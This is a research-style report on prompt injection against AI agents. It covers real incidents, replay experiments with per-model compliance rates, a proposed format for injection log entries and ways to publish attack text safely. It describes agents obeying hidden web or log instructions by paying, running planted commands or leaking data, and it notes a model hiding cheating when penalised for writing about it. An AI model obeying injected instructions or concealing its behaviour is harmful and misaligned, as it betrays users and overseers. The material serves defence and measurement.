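In late February 2026, an automated account called hackerbot-claw attacked GitHub projects belonging to Microsoft, Datadog and others. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) reports that it ran its own code on several targets and stole credentials by exploiting their workflows, the automated jobs that GitHub runs when a project changes. It also planted instructions in a configuration file for a code reviewer based on Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* reports that Claude detected the instructions and refused to follow them. Recording the whole campaign as a successful prompt injection would therefore wrongly attribute to the injection break-ins that exploited badly configured workflows.

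The evidence for an attack's final effect can also be stronger than the evidence for how the attacker achieved it. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, which installed a second agent called OpenClaw on users' machines. The Next Web reports that it affected roughly 4,000 systems in eight hours. The release itself is not in doubt, because the package was public and Cline confirmed it. The method is less certain. The Next Web states as fact that an injection in the title of a GitHub issue (a bug report or request) let the attackers steal a publishing token. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the actor "reportedly" exploited a prompt injection in the Claude-based workflow that sorted Cline's issues, together with a weakness in how GitHub stores files between jobs. A researcher had confirmed the injection flaw on a copy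 of the project, which shows that it could be exploited. Logs of what the model read and did would show whether the attacker exploited it.

To see whether the attack using the fake Python library had worked, Zscaler checked the cryptocurrency wallet that would receive payments. The site's price was $3 by card or about 0.0012 ether. SC Media reports that the wallet had received some payments, but none for that amount of ether. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out a successful attack, because a card payment would not appear in the wallet. Even a matching payment would not have proved that an AI agent had paid, since the site showed the same payment options to human visitors.

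Zscaler also gave an agent browsing and payment tools in a closed test environment and ran it with 26 different models. Four of them made the payment, with no real money at risk. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, says that the campaigns resulted in "financial losses" and classifies the harm as having already happened. Zscaler had reported no such losses. The entry seems to count the test payments as real losses, and anyone who counts incidents from the monitor will repeat the error.

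### Replaying lures from the web

Zscaler's experiment is an example of replay testing, in which researchers give a captured lure to an AI system they control and record what the system does. A successful replay shows that the lure can make that particular system comply, but not that it ever did so in the field.

Khodayari and colleagues ran the broadest replay of text from the web. They chose one page at random for each distinct text in their collection, then drew 100 of these pages at random. They asked 13 models to summarise each page in four formats, which gave 5,200 runs. People read every output and recorded whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarising the page, and whether it had pointed out the injection.

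| Models | Runs | Complied | Recognised the injection | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, up to 8 billion parameters (3 models) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 57 (4.8%) | 195 (16.2%) |
| Medium, 8 to 70 billion (5 models) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 414 (20.7%) | 284 (14.2%) |
| Large, 70 billion or more (3 models) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 166 (13.8%) | 144 (12.0%) |
| Closed, size not public (2 models) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 201 (25.1%) | 31 (3.9%) |
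| All | 5,200 | 81 (1.6%) | 838 (16.1%) | 654 (12.6%) |

The models complied in 81 runs, or about 1.6%. In most runs, they summarised the page without following or mentioning the injection. In six runs, the model identified the malicious instruction but still followed it, for example by switching to German or returning the requested output with a warning about the page. A test that recorded only warnings would have counted those six runs as successful defences.

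The format of the page mattered a great deal:

| What the model received | Complied | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the HTML stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| A structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The full HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| The raw response, including HTTP headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models given plain text complied most often, in 8% of runs. The medium and closed models complied 17 times in total, and the published rates imply that all 17 were on plain text. Khodayari and colleagues think that stripping out the HTML removes signs that a passage is hidden, such as comment marks or styling, so the passage looks like part of the article. That is plausible, but plain text is also much shorter, so the injection makes up more of what the model reads. The experiment changed both things at once, so it can't separate their effects.

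The low rate for raw responses is weak evidence of resistance, because many raw pages exceeded the context window, which is the most text a model can take in at once. A run that fails before the model produces a summary doesn't count as resistance. Leaving out the failed runs raises the rate only from 0.2% to about 0.3% for raw responses and from 1.1% to about 1.4% for HTML, so the failures don't explain the whole gap. But small models had the most trouble with long inputs and were also the most likely to comply, so their missing answers might have raised the rates further.

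An HTTP header reaches the model only in the raw format. If any of the 100 texts came from headers, the models never received them in the other three formats, so those runs can't show whether a model would have complied. Anyone replaying an attack should confirm that the text is in the model's input before counting a run as a refusal or a failure to comply.

### Replaying an attack on a code reviewer

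Cloudflare's test of comments aimed at AI code reviewers, described earlier, covered 100 malicious or abusive scripts and seven models. The first round, of 2,700 calls, used short extracts with the comments in one block at the top. Its results suggested that the comments mostly made models more suspicious. The second round, of 18,400 calls, used much longer scripts, scattered the comments through the code and varied their number and language.

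The added comments affected the models differently. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the scripts without added comments, but only 67% with 20 comments. Another flagged more scripts as the number of comments grew, reaching 91% at 1,000 comments. One of the flagship models went from 67% to 76% with 1,000 comments. One model flagged 14 percentage points more scripts when the comments were in Russian. The script that prompted the study had thousands of repeated lines, so it resembled the versions that several models flagged more often.

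Some of the apparent effect of the comments' share of the file may be an effect of file size. Detection fell when comments took up less than 1% of the file and was almost complete when they took up more than a quarter. But the same twenty comments make up a smaller share of a larger file, so the group below 1% probably includes more of the huge files. Cloudflare found that models caught nearly all malicious scripts under 500 kilobytes and only 12% to 18% of those over 3 megabytes, regardless of the comments' content. In one size group, adding a moderate number of comments raised detection by 4.9 points.

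Comparing the same script with and without comments avoids this problem, so the fall from 90% to 67% is more convincing. An operator needs a comparison run before blaming an injection for a wrong verdict, because the models missed, on average, about a third of the malicious scripts even with no added comments.

When measuring detection, Cloudflare left out answers that did not follow the required format. At 1,000 or more comments, two flagship models sometimes returned garbled text or refused to answer. Leaving those answers out is reasonable for that purpose, but an attacker may not need a favourable verdict. If a review system lets scripts through when the model gives no usable answer, an attacker can succeed by causing that failure. The number of failures belongs next to the detection rate, as in the results from Khodayari and colleagues.

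### Why these are not real-world success rates

Neither experiment shows that 1.6% of injections on the web succeed, because each covered only one task, summarising a page or judging a script. The models also had no live tools, so the researchers could see changes in an answer but not whether an agent would have sent an email or deleted a file. Khodayari and colleagues say that other tasks and longer workflows could make agents either more or less susceptible.

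The mix of tests also differs from what AI systems encounter. Khodayari and colleagues removed duplicates, so a text copied onto thousands of pages counted the same as one that appeared once. This helps to test many wordings but gives a poor estimate of what happens on an average visit. Cloudflare's researchers chose where to put their comments and used a program to insert them, and they acknowledge that real attackers may write subtler ones. They also had to shorten 47 of the 100 scripts to fit the models' limits.

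Newer models have since replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-5.4, one of the two closed models in the web experiment. Cloudflare doesn't name its seven models, so outsiders can't check which are still in use. It also warns that hosting companies may process requests and answers differently, so the same model can give different results with different hosts.

A rough formula shows how much is missing:

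successful attacks = visits × share in which the model reads the text × share of those in which it complies × share of those with an outside effect

Suppose AI agents visit pages with a lure 10,000 times, the text reaches the model in half of those visits, and the model complies in 1.6% of the cases where it does, or 80 times. If the agent has the access it needs to carry out the request in a quarter of those 80 cases, 20 attacks succeed, and if it has that access in only one in twenty, 4 do. A replay helps to estimate how often models comply, but the other numbers have to come from the operators of deployed systems.

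Results also vary widely with the attack and the agent. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested whether instructions in a web page could make an agent using a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, send data to an outside address. The agent did so in about 88% of runs. Neither 88% nor 1.6% is a general success rate for prompt injection. In *Silent Egress*, the researchers wrote the attack and gave the agent a way to send the data, whereas most of the web texts in the other experiment are jokes, notices and demands for nonsense that their writers may never have tested.

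### How to replay a lure safely

There is no standard procedure for replaying a lure, but published tests provide several good precedents. Khodayari and colleagues worked offline on sampled pages and did not test attacks on live systems. A saved copy is better evidence than the live page, because the site's owner can change the page between runs and may notice the visits. If the lure depends on a script or a second page, the tester should save that and serve it locally too.

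Zscaler's agent had payment tools but no real funds. To test other requests the same way, a tester can give the agent a fake mailbox, invented customer records and a command line on a disposable virtual machine, all of which record what the agent tries to do. If fake access keys appear in an outgoing message, the tester can see exactly what the agent would have leaked. The machine should block all outgoing connections, except the one to the model's provider if the model runs elsewhere. The credential for that connection should be kept where the agent cannot reach it.

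The agent's own restrictions are not enough to keep real credentials on the machine safe. Microsoft (2026) began examining AI tools in GitHub workflows after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. It found that Claude Code Action, which runs Anthropic's coding agent in those workflows, removed secrets from the environment of the commands it ran but did not apply the same protection to its file-reading tool. That tool could read a system file containing the workflow's API key. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw, but a test agent could find a similar, unknown gap.

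Each lure needs several runs, because a model can answer the same input differently each time. If a lure makes a system comply 8% of the time, a single run will probably miss it, but 30 runs have about a 92% chance of catching it at least once. Even if the system never complies in 30 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. *Silent Egress* used 30 runs for each of 16 set-ups. It also included 120 runs on harmless pages, in which the agent never contacted the attacker's address, so the researchers could be fairly confident that the injection caused the traffic. For a captured lure, the best comparison is the same page with only the injection removed.

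The other sources a model sees can also change the result. Zscaler tested a second site, which impersonated the cryptocurrency service DeBank and contained hidden text calling the site the official source. None of the 26 models accepted the fake site when they were also given the real one. One model accepted it alongside other web sources that did not include the real site, and a different model accepted it when it was the only source. Testing only one of these arrangements would have missed at least one of the two models that accepted the fake site.

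A replay report should therefore include enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

- the model's exact version, the date and the company hosting it
- the task, the system prompt and the tools available
- the format of the page and confirmation that the injection was in the model's input
- any changes to the captured text or its position
- the number of runs, with separate counts for full compliance, partial compliance, recognition and failure
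- the results of the comparison runs.

This list is a recommendation, as is deciding what counts as partial compliance before reading the outputs, because it is easy to stretch the definition after seeing an odd answer. A sentence such as "the agent attempted the payment in 3 of 30 runs, and in none of 30 without the hidden text" is more useful than "the attack works". A log entry should keep that result separate from what happened in the field.

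## What should a log entry record?

A good log entry lets a stranger check what was found, look for the same thing elsewhere and, if necessary, disagree with the collector's interpretation. Log entries have no agreed format. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on input from 23 experts, reports that no security reporting standard exists for AI agents. Collectors design their records for their own purposes, and most of these records leave out the AI system.

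### What existing records contain

Unit 42 gives each of its twelve cases a table with six rows: the website, the injected text, the attacker's intent, the delivery method, the jailbreak method and the severity. The tables make the cases easy to compare. But the injected text is a screenshot, so readers can't search it, see invisible characters or tell a Cyrillic letter from an identical Latin one. This may be deliberate, since the article also includes an instruction to AI agents not to extract text from its images. The tables have no row for the date, the AI system or the outcome.

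Khodayari and colleagues saved each match with its context, position and carrier so that they could tell injections from quotations. They added the purpose, visibility and provenance later, in separate steps.

The Botsters Observatory records which check flagged a post, so readers can separate posts that matched a known pattern from those that only the classifier flagged. It does not record whether an agent on the forum read the post or how the agent responded.

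The fullest of these records comes from PromptIntel, the shared database of adversarial prompts that Thomas Roccia developed. dogesec reproduces one from November 2025. It includes:

- the prompt, with a title, an author and a creation date
- a detection rule
- the severity, category, type of threat and possible impact
- the models, threat actors and malware hashes linked to the prompt
- tags, references and suggested mitigations, all of them empty in this example
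- the number of views and readers' ratings.

The prompt in this record is a request for code that runs commands received over a network, so the record describes someone using a model as a tool. The format suits that kind of case best, since it has no field for a web page or a carrier. The "Models" field lists GPT-4 but not the tools it had. The record's severity is medium, but the detection rule inside it is rated high. Both ratings may be reasonable, but a reader can't tell who chose each one or why.

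The AI Incident Database uses two forms, described in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026). An editor first enters a source, such as a news article, with its address, title, authors, publication date, download date and full text. The editor then writes or updates a short account of the incident, with the date, the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. This second form is one of the few with a field for the AI system. But the database collects cases of harm and near harm, and normally excludes demonstrations that harmed nobody. A lure that no system is known to have followed would count at most as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard without a qualifying event.

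MITRE, the organisation behind the ATLAS catalogue, runs a separate scheme in which companies share incidents confidentially. Colter, Bendelac and colleagues (2024), in *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI*, list four kinds of information as vital for improving defences: the affected AI components, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. Companies submit incidents under a data-sharing agreement, and MITRE keeps them in a protected database (Liaghati and Baker, 2024). With this protection, a company may be willing to tell MITRE things about its systems that it would not publish.

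The table compares the public formats.

| | Unit 42 | Khodayari and colleagues | Botsters | PromptIntel | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the find | No | No, but all archive matches come from one month's edition | Yes | Only the record's creation date | Date of the incident |
| Injected text | Screenshot | Phrase and context | Sanitised copy | Full text | Only if the source quotes it |
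| Carrier | Partly, as a delivery method | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI system | No | No | No | Model name | Yes |
| Its tools and permissions | No | No | No | No | No separate field |
| What it did | No | No | No | Possible impact only | In the description |

The last two rows have the most gaps, partly because somebody who finds an injected line on a web page has no AI system to describe. Operators have this information but are often reluctant to share it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that reporting to public incident databases is voluntary, so they usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning, which could help explain how an injection succeeded.

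### One list of fields

The list below combines the useful parts of these records with the recommendations in the two papers on agent incidents. It is a proposal, not an established standard.

**The find**

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Type: field observation, demonstration, test or accident | Keeps tests out of counts of real attempts |
| Place: full address, mailbox, file or package version | Lets someone look for the text again |
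| Dates first seen and last checked | Shows how long the lure was live, at a minimum |
| How the collector found it | Shows what the same method would have missed |
| Number of copies, and related entries | Prevents one copied text from looking like many attacks |
| Who recorded it | Gives later readers someone to ask |

The location recorded in a log entry may be a file rather than a web page. Khodayari and colleagues found 284 injections in files that describe a whole site to visiting software, such as sitemap.xml. An entry for a package or agent skill needs the version as well as the name, because the next version may not contain the injected text.

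Whoever keeps the log must also decide what counts as one entry. In the web survey, 68% of the affected hosts had a single injection and 16 hosts had more than 100 each. A practical rule is one entry for each distinct text on each site, with a count of its copies. The scam advertisement with 24 versions of the same request would be one entry with 24 parts. Under Atherton and McGregor's similar rule for campaigns, an editor may record a campaign and also one event within it that has its own date, victim or consequence, but shouldn't create a record for every post.

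**The text and its carrier**

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Exact text, including invisible characters | Other people need it to test systems and search for copies |
| Surrounding text | Shows whether the passage is an instruction or a quotation |
| Carrier, named precisely | Shows which systems could have read the text |
| Visibility, with the measurements behind it | Definitions of "hidden" differ |
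| Provenance | Separates a site's own text from a stranger's comment |
| Stored copy and its hash | Lets someone check the other fields |

A log entry should describe the injection's carrier precisely. Of the 7,887 header injections in the web survey, 6,535 were in a header named X-AI, and the researchers now suggest this pattern as a starting point for finding more injections. Nobody could have seen the pattern if they had recorded only "HTTP header". Similarly, "alternative text of an image" is better than "HTML", because some programs keep that text when they simplify a page and others drop it.

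The exact text of an attack is easy to lose. In SecurityBreak's *Why Prompts Are the New IOCs You Didn’t See Coming!* (2025), Roccia complains that a report by Anthropic on criminal uses of its model Claude left out the prompts. He used AI models to help him write the prompts that the criminals had probably used, then built detection rules from them. He says clearly that these prompts are guesses, but anyone who copied them into a log without that warning would turn them into false evidence, so an entry needs to mark any reconstructed or translated text.

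It can also be uncertain who placed an injection. Khodayari and colleagues attributed 78.4% of the injections they found to site operators, 20.1% to contributors such as employers posting jobs, and 1.4% to users posting comments. None of these categories covers an intruder who has taken over a site, whose text could look exactly like the operator's. If the collector knows only that the text is in a part of the site that the operator normally controls, the entry should record only that.

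**The AI system and its permissions**

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Product, model and exact version | A newer version may behave differently |
| The user's request and the system prompt | Shows what the system was supposed to do |
| The input the model received | Shows whether the injection reached it, and in what format |
| Tools, permissions and data within reach | Sets a limit on what the injection could achieve |
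| Memory read and written | An injection can take effect in a later session |
| The answer and every attempted tool call, with times | Shows what the system did |
| Effects outside the system | Separates an attempt from a loss |

A web survey will have nothing to enter in these seven fields, and writing "no system observed" is better than leaving them blank. For an operator, this group of fields is the most important. If a page instructs an agent to email a file to a stranger and the agent sends nothing, the agent may have no email tool or may have disregarded the instruction, a filter may have blocked the message, or the user may have refused permission. The operator needs to know which, because an agent that tried and failed may succeed elsewhere. The list of tools and the attempted calls usually show what happened.

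Pustozerova and colleagues recommend describing an agent incident as a sequence of steps, because an agent may read a page, save a note, pass work to another agent and act much later. They include memory reads and writes so that an investigator can identify tampering. They also warn that the parts of an agent may run on machines whose clocks differ. Giving each step a number and a link to the step that caused it is safer than relying on timestamps alone.

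Much of this information can't be reconstructed later, since an agent may combine tools and outside content in a way that no test covered, so the operator has to start logging before anything goes wrong. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems log events and that the logs be kept for at least six months, but recent amendments have postponed these requirements until at least December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the rules don't specify fields for tool calls or memory, and that six months may be too short if an attacker plants instructions gradually.

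The agent's written reasoning is also worth keeping, though it may not explain why the agent acted. Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which penalising a model for writing about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour.

**The assessment**

| Field | Why it is needed |
|---|---|
| Requested effects and likely target | Lets readers find attempts relevant to their own systems |
| Labels, with the scheme and its version | Definitions change |
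| How far the attempt got | Separates presence from compliance and harm |
| Results of any replay | A test shows what can happen, not what did |
| Severity for this system | The same request can be harmless elsewhere |
| Confidence, with reasons | Shows which judgements are weak |
| Assessor and date | Lets a later analyst revise the judgement |

Requiring all 26 fields in these tables would discourage people from reporting anything. MITRE kept the number of required fields small to make sharing easier, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). A sensible minimum is the type of find, the place, the date, the text or a stored copy, the carrier and how the collector found it. An operator that saw its own system read the text should add the system's tools and the calls it attempted.

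A log needs a rule for blank fields, because a reader may take a blank to mean "none". In OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* for STIX, a standard machine-readable format for exchanging threat information, a missing count of affected people or systems means that the sender isn't sharing the number. To report none, the sender has to enter zero. An injection log can follow the same rule and use "unknown", as it does for labels.

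### Preserving the evidence

Someone can correct the rest of the entry only by using the stored copy, so it is best to save that copy before doing any analysis. For a web page, that means the server's complete response, including the headers, any redirects and the scripts the page loads. WARC, the format Common Crawl uses, is a good choice because it keeps the headers and content together. For an email, it means saving the original message with its full source, since forwarding can change the hidden parts.

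A saved response may lack text that a script adds later, as on the scam page in Unit 42's article. A collector therefore also needs a copy of the page after its scripts have run, and a screenshot to show what a visitor would see. The entry should state how long the browser waited, because a two-second wait would miss text that appears after ten seconds.

Other details of the fetch matter because a site can send different pages to different visitors:

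- the program and version, and how it identified itself to the site
- the country and network it connected from
- whether it was logged in or had cookies from an earlier visit
- whether it ran scripts.

These details help explain why an injection has disappeared, which was often unclear in the web survey. If a collector fetches a page twice with identical settings and the text is gone the second time, removal is the more likely explanation.

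The collector should then calculate a hash of each saved file, for example with SHA-256. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash, so anyone who has the original hash can check that the file hasn't changed. The hash doesn't prove that the file came from the website, because somebody could fabricate a page and then hash it. Sending the hash to an outside party on the same day at least shows that the file existed by then. An independent copy, such as one in the Internet Archive, is stronger evidence of what the site was serving.

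A file hash is also a poor way to find other copies of a lure. Two fetches of the same page can differ by an advertisement or a session number, which gives them unrelated hashes. Simplified text, like the kind Khodayari and colleagues used to group templates, works better for searching, but it lacks details, such as unusual punctuation, that might show how the attacker tried to evade a filter. A log entry should therefore keep the original text and add the simplified version in a separate field.

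Atherton and McGregor give editors of the AI Incident Database a useful rule for converting sources to plain text, which is to change the formatting without rewriting anything and to keep the original file when the conversion is drastic. They also tell editors to remove menus, advertisements and duplicate captions. That makes sense for a news article, but on a page with an injection, any of these could carry it. Copies of articles can also be incomplete. The database's copy of Roccia's post replaces his detection rules with notes that send readers to the original, so the copy would not preserve the rules if the original disappeared.

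Attack text stored in a log can still work as an injection. If a security team uses an AI assistant to summarise its log, the assistant will read every attack in it. Pustozerova and colleagues list attacks on the reporting system among the risks their experts raised. It is safer to keep the raw text in a separate file that such assistants can't open, and to put a description in the main entry.

### Keeping facts and judgements apart

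A log entry should record the text of an injection separately from opinions about its purpose, which may change. If both are in one field, an analyst who corrects the opinion may alter the evidence, and a reader can't tell which words came from the attacker. The AI Incident Database avoids this by keeping the source separate from the editor's account of the incident.

David Greenwood's dogesec proposal does the same in STIX. The format already distinguishes observables, which are things someone can log, such as a file or a domain, from indicators, which contain an analyst's judgement and a pattern to search for. It has no observable for natural language, so Greenwood defined one called "ai-prompt", which contains the text, an identifier and a reference to a definition that other software can use to read the new type.

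A separate indicator contains the interpretation. In Greenwood's example, it has a name, a search pattern, a start date, a confidence of 85 and a label for prompt manipulation. A third object links the indicator to a technique in MITRE ATLAS. If an analyst later decides that the prompt was harmless, they can lower the confidence or change the label without editing the prompt's text.

Filigran's connector for the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI already imports each PromptIntel prompt as an observable and creates a linked indicator for it.

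The search pattern was the weak part of the original proposal because it matched only the exact text. In a follow-up post, dogesec replaces it with a rule for NOVA, Roccia's detection tool. A NOVA rule can combine keywords, similarity in meaning to a sample sentence, and a question that a language model answers about the prompt, so it can catch rewordings. It also more clearly reflects the analyst's judgement, since two analysts could write quite different rules for the same text.

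Converting a record automatically can create judgements that nobody made. The follow-up post takes the indicator's confidence from PromptIntel's average user rating. The sample record has an average of 0 because nobody has rated it, so a literal conversion would show zero confidence instead of "not assessed". It would also turn the entry "anonymous researcher" into a threat actor of that name.

The ai-prompt object also lacks most of what an injection log needs. In the published example, it has no date, place or carrier, and Greenwood acknowledges that STIX has no easy way to express what the targeted system could do. He suggests adding a "sighting", a STIX record that somebody has seen something, when a prompt turns up in a working system. A sighting could at least supply the date and the observer. Until somebody extends the format further, the AI system's details will have to go in a linked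 note or a custom object.

Some fields are hard to classify as observation or assessment. One test is whether a second person could check the entry against the stored evidence without guessing what the text's author wanted. The text's colour and its contrast with the background pass this test. "Hidden" depends on a threshold, and "hidden to deceive" depends on a motive, so both belong in the assessment.

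### An invented example

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant to recommend a kettle, and the assistant reads a comparison page at shop.example. The page contains hidden instructions for AI systems to favour one seller and to send the customer's order history to an outside address. The assistant recommends that seller but does not send the order history. The details below are invented.

| Field | Entry |
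|---|---|
| **The find** | |
| Type | Field observation |
| Place | shop.example, kettle comparison page |
| First seen; last checked | 3 November 2026, 14:05 UTC; 5 November, still present |
| How found | Customer complained about the recommendation; operator searched the log |
| Copies; related entries | 1; none known |
| Recorded by | Operator's security team |
| **The text and its carrier** | |
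| Exact text | In restricted file 1. Structure: [address to AI systems] [order to favour SELLER A] [order to send ORDER HISTORY to OUTSIDE ADDRESS] |
| Surrounding text | Product descriptions; nothing presents the passage as an example |
| Carrier | Page element below the second product |
| Visibility | Font size 0 |
| Provenance | Unknown; sellers can edit their own descriptions |
| Stored copy | Server response, page after 30 seconds and screenshot, each with a SHA-256 hash; fetched with scripts on, logged out, identifying as the assistant |
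| **The AI system and its permissions** | |
| Product, model and version | Invented assistant, version 4.1; model version in restricted file 2 |
| User's request; system prompt | "Recommend a good kettle"; system prompt in restricted file 2 |
| Input received | Plain text of the page, including the hidden passage |
| Tools and data | Can read order history and open any web address; needs approval to buy |
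| Memory | No reads or writes |
| Answer and tool calls | Recommended Seller A; one call, to open the page |
| Outside effects | Order records sent: 0. Purchases: 0 |
| **The assessment** | |
| Requested effects; target | Favour a seller, send private data; shopping assistants |
| Labels | Indirect prompt injection (observed), exfiltration through a tool (requested); ATLAS, November 2026 release |
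| How far it got | Read; probably complied in part; no outside effect |
| Replay | Recommended Seller A in 17 of 20 runs with the passage and 6 of 20 without it; sent nothing in any run |
| Severity | Medium for this assistant, which has the access that the second request needs |
| Confidence | High that the model received the text; moderate that it changed the recommendation |
| Assessor and date | Analyst B, 5 November 2026 |

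Recording the two requests separately prevents a misleading total. In a single success field, "yes" might suggest that the assistant leaked the order history, while "no" would hide the biased recommendation.

Readers need the tools field to interpret the zero. The assistant could read the order history and open any web address, so it could have carried out the second request by including the data in an address. If it had been unable to open addresses, readers could learn very little from the zero about how it handles such instructions.

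The confidence is only moderate because the assistant sometimes recommends Seller A without the passage. It did so in 6 of 20 runs, so about 6 of the 17 recommendations with the passage would probably have happened anyway. If the passage never makes Seller A less likely, it accounts for the other 11, or about 65% of the 17. The replay is good evidence that the passage can influence this assistant, but it can't show whether the passage caused the recommendation in the customer's session.

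Now suppose that on 12 November the operator discovers that its network filter blocks some outgoing requests before the log records them. The assistant may therefore have tried to send the order history. The stored page and the log stay as they are, and so does the zero for records sent, because the filter would have stopped the data from leaving. The assessment of 5 November treated "sent nothing" as a sign that the assistant disregarded the request. A second analyst adds a new assessment, dated 12 November, that changes this to "unknown whether it tried". The earlier assessment stays in the entry so that anyone who relied on it can see what changed and why.

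## How can an attempt be published without passing the attack on?

If a report publishes a prompt injection, another attacker can copy it, or an AI system that reads the report can follow it. The second risk is small for reports on ordinary malware, because printing a program's code doesn't run it. But a prompt injection is text, so a full quotation can be a working copy of the attack.

There is no standard for safely publishing the text of an attack. Writers can defang addresses, replace or describe the wording, add warnings and restrict who receives the details. All of these measures leave some risk, and most also remove information defenders could use.

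### AI systems as readers

An analyst may ask an AI assistant to summarise a security article or turn it into a list of indicators. The assistant then reads every attack the article quotes, as it would with an injection log. The risk seems modest for plain summaries, since models complied in only 1.6% of runs in the replay of web pages. It may be greater for an agent that can run commands.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that read logs to investigate faults in cloud systems. An attacker can often get text into a log by causing an error, because the error message usually repeats the user's input. Shah wrote 42 log entries, 32 with planted instructions and 10 harmless ones for comparison, and gave each model every entry five times under each prompt. The test system intercepted the agents' commands instead of running them.

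The table compares two prompts. One allowed the agent to fix problems, and the other told it only to investigate and report. The last column uses the prompt that allowed fixes.

| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to fix problems | Ran it when told only to report | Ran a dangerous command after a harmless entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
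| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last column is especially relevant to published reports. Some of the harmless entries described resolved incidents and the commands people had used, and Shah wanted to see whether a model would run those commands again. An agent faces a similar problem when it reads a security article that quotes an old attack. When prompted only to report, no model ran a dangerous command after a harmless entry.

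As in the replay of web pages, a model sometimes recognised an attack but still acted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 pointed out the injection in 115 of 160 runs and never ran the planted command, but in 31 runs it ran another command that Shah's test classed as dangerous.

Microsoft's filter caught 1 of the 32 instructions planted in the logs, Google's caught none, and an open-source classifier caught 1. All three caught the same instructions when Shah submitted them without the surrounding log. A filter might also miss an attack quoted in an article because of the text around it, although Shah did not test this.

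The 86.2% is not an estimate of how often a report will affect its readers' assistants. Shah wrote the instructions for agents whose job includes running repair commands, and gave them tools that accepted any command. Newer models have also replaced some of those he tested in April 2026. An analyst can avoid most of the danger by using an assistant without tools, but a report's writer can't control what readers use.

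### Defanging addresses

Defanging means rewriting an address so that people can read it but software won't open it by accident. Unit 42, for example, writes "hxxps" instead of "https" and puts square brackets around dots. Otherwise, an email program or PDF viewer may turn the address into a link, and some mail systems open links automatically to scan them. Opening the address can deliver malware, reveal which organisation is investigating or warn the attacker.

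People defang addresses in many ways, which makes it hard for software to restore them. *Safe and Reversible Sharing of Malicious URLs and Indicators* (Grimminck, 2026) proposes a single form. The proposal is an independent submission to the RFC series, in which internet engineers publish technical specifications. It is not an Internet Standard, and the June 2026 draft expires on 12 December.

Under this proposal, a program puts brackets around the protocol name, every dot in the site's name and the @ in an email address. For example, `https://shop.example/kettles` becomes `[https]://shop[.]example/kettles`. Dots later in the address, such as one in a file name, stay as they are. If the address contains a second address, as some redirect links do, the program defangs that one too.

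Grimminck advises against using "hxxp" in new reports. He also warns that partial defanging gives a false sense of security, because software may still recognise what remains as a link. Unit 42's article defangs one site's name inconsistently, bracketing only one of its two dots in a table but both in the caption below.

A program should restore an address only where nothing can open it automatically, and should change only complete addresses. Search patterns also commonly use `[.]` to match a dot, so replacing every `[.]` in an injection log could damage the log's detection rules.

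Defanging does little to stop a language model, which can work out the original address. An agent that follows a quoted instruction may remove the brackets itself. Grimminck's proposal covers only addresses and similar indicators, so quoted instructions have to be made safe some other way.

### Replacing the injected text

Unit 42 published the injected text as screenshots, which only partly keeps AI systems from reading it. Software that reads only the page's text will miss words inside an image, but many models can read them. Screenshots also prevent defenders from searching the text.

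The words can also appear elsewhere on the page, such as in the alternative text that usually accompanies an image and describes it for people who can't see it. The alternative text for one of Unit 42's screenshots repeats the lure word for word, so even a text-only reader receives it. The article also prints destructive commands from another case in its main text. Before publishing, a writer should extract all the text from the finished page, including image descriptions, and check it for anything that still works as an instruction.

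Placeholders keep the text searchable. Khodayari and colleagues used them for details such as a topic or a domain. Most of their published templates therefore still contain the order to ignore earlier instructions, and many also contain the new task, so an AI system could still follow them. To make a text safe, a writer has to replace the order and the requested action, but can leave harmless details in place.

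A structural description leaves out the original wording altogether. It can state the text's language and length, the order of its parts, what its author asks for, whose authority the author claims and how the author disguised the text. A filter developer can learn what to look for from a description such as "Two sentences in English, the first claiming approval from a compliance team and the second requesting a favourable verdict, with invisible characters between the letters". But two developers could write quite different test texts from that description, so their results would not be comparable. Readers also can't check whether the person who wrote the description understood the original.

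Encoding a quotation in Base64 does not make it safe to publish, because attackers use the same encoding and many models can decode it. If other researchers need the exact text, it is better to share it in a separate password-protected file. The password should not appear beside the download link, where an agent with a command line could find and use it.

### Warnings and delimiters

Unit 42 advises people not to feed the page to an AI agent. The directive to agents below that advice includes an instruction not to open the addresses in the list of indicators.

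This warning is most likely to help a model that is unsure whether a passage is an example. Because the warning is only text on a web page, an agent that reliably ignores instructions in web pages will ignore it too, but doesn't need it. An agent that follows such instructions may follow the warning, the attack text or both.

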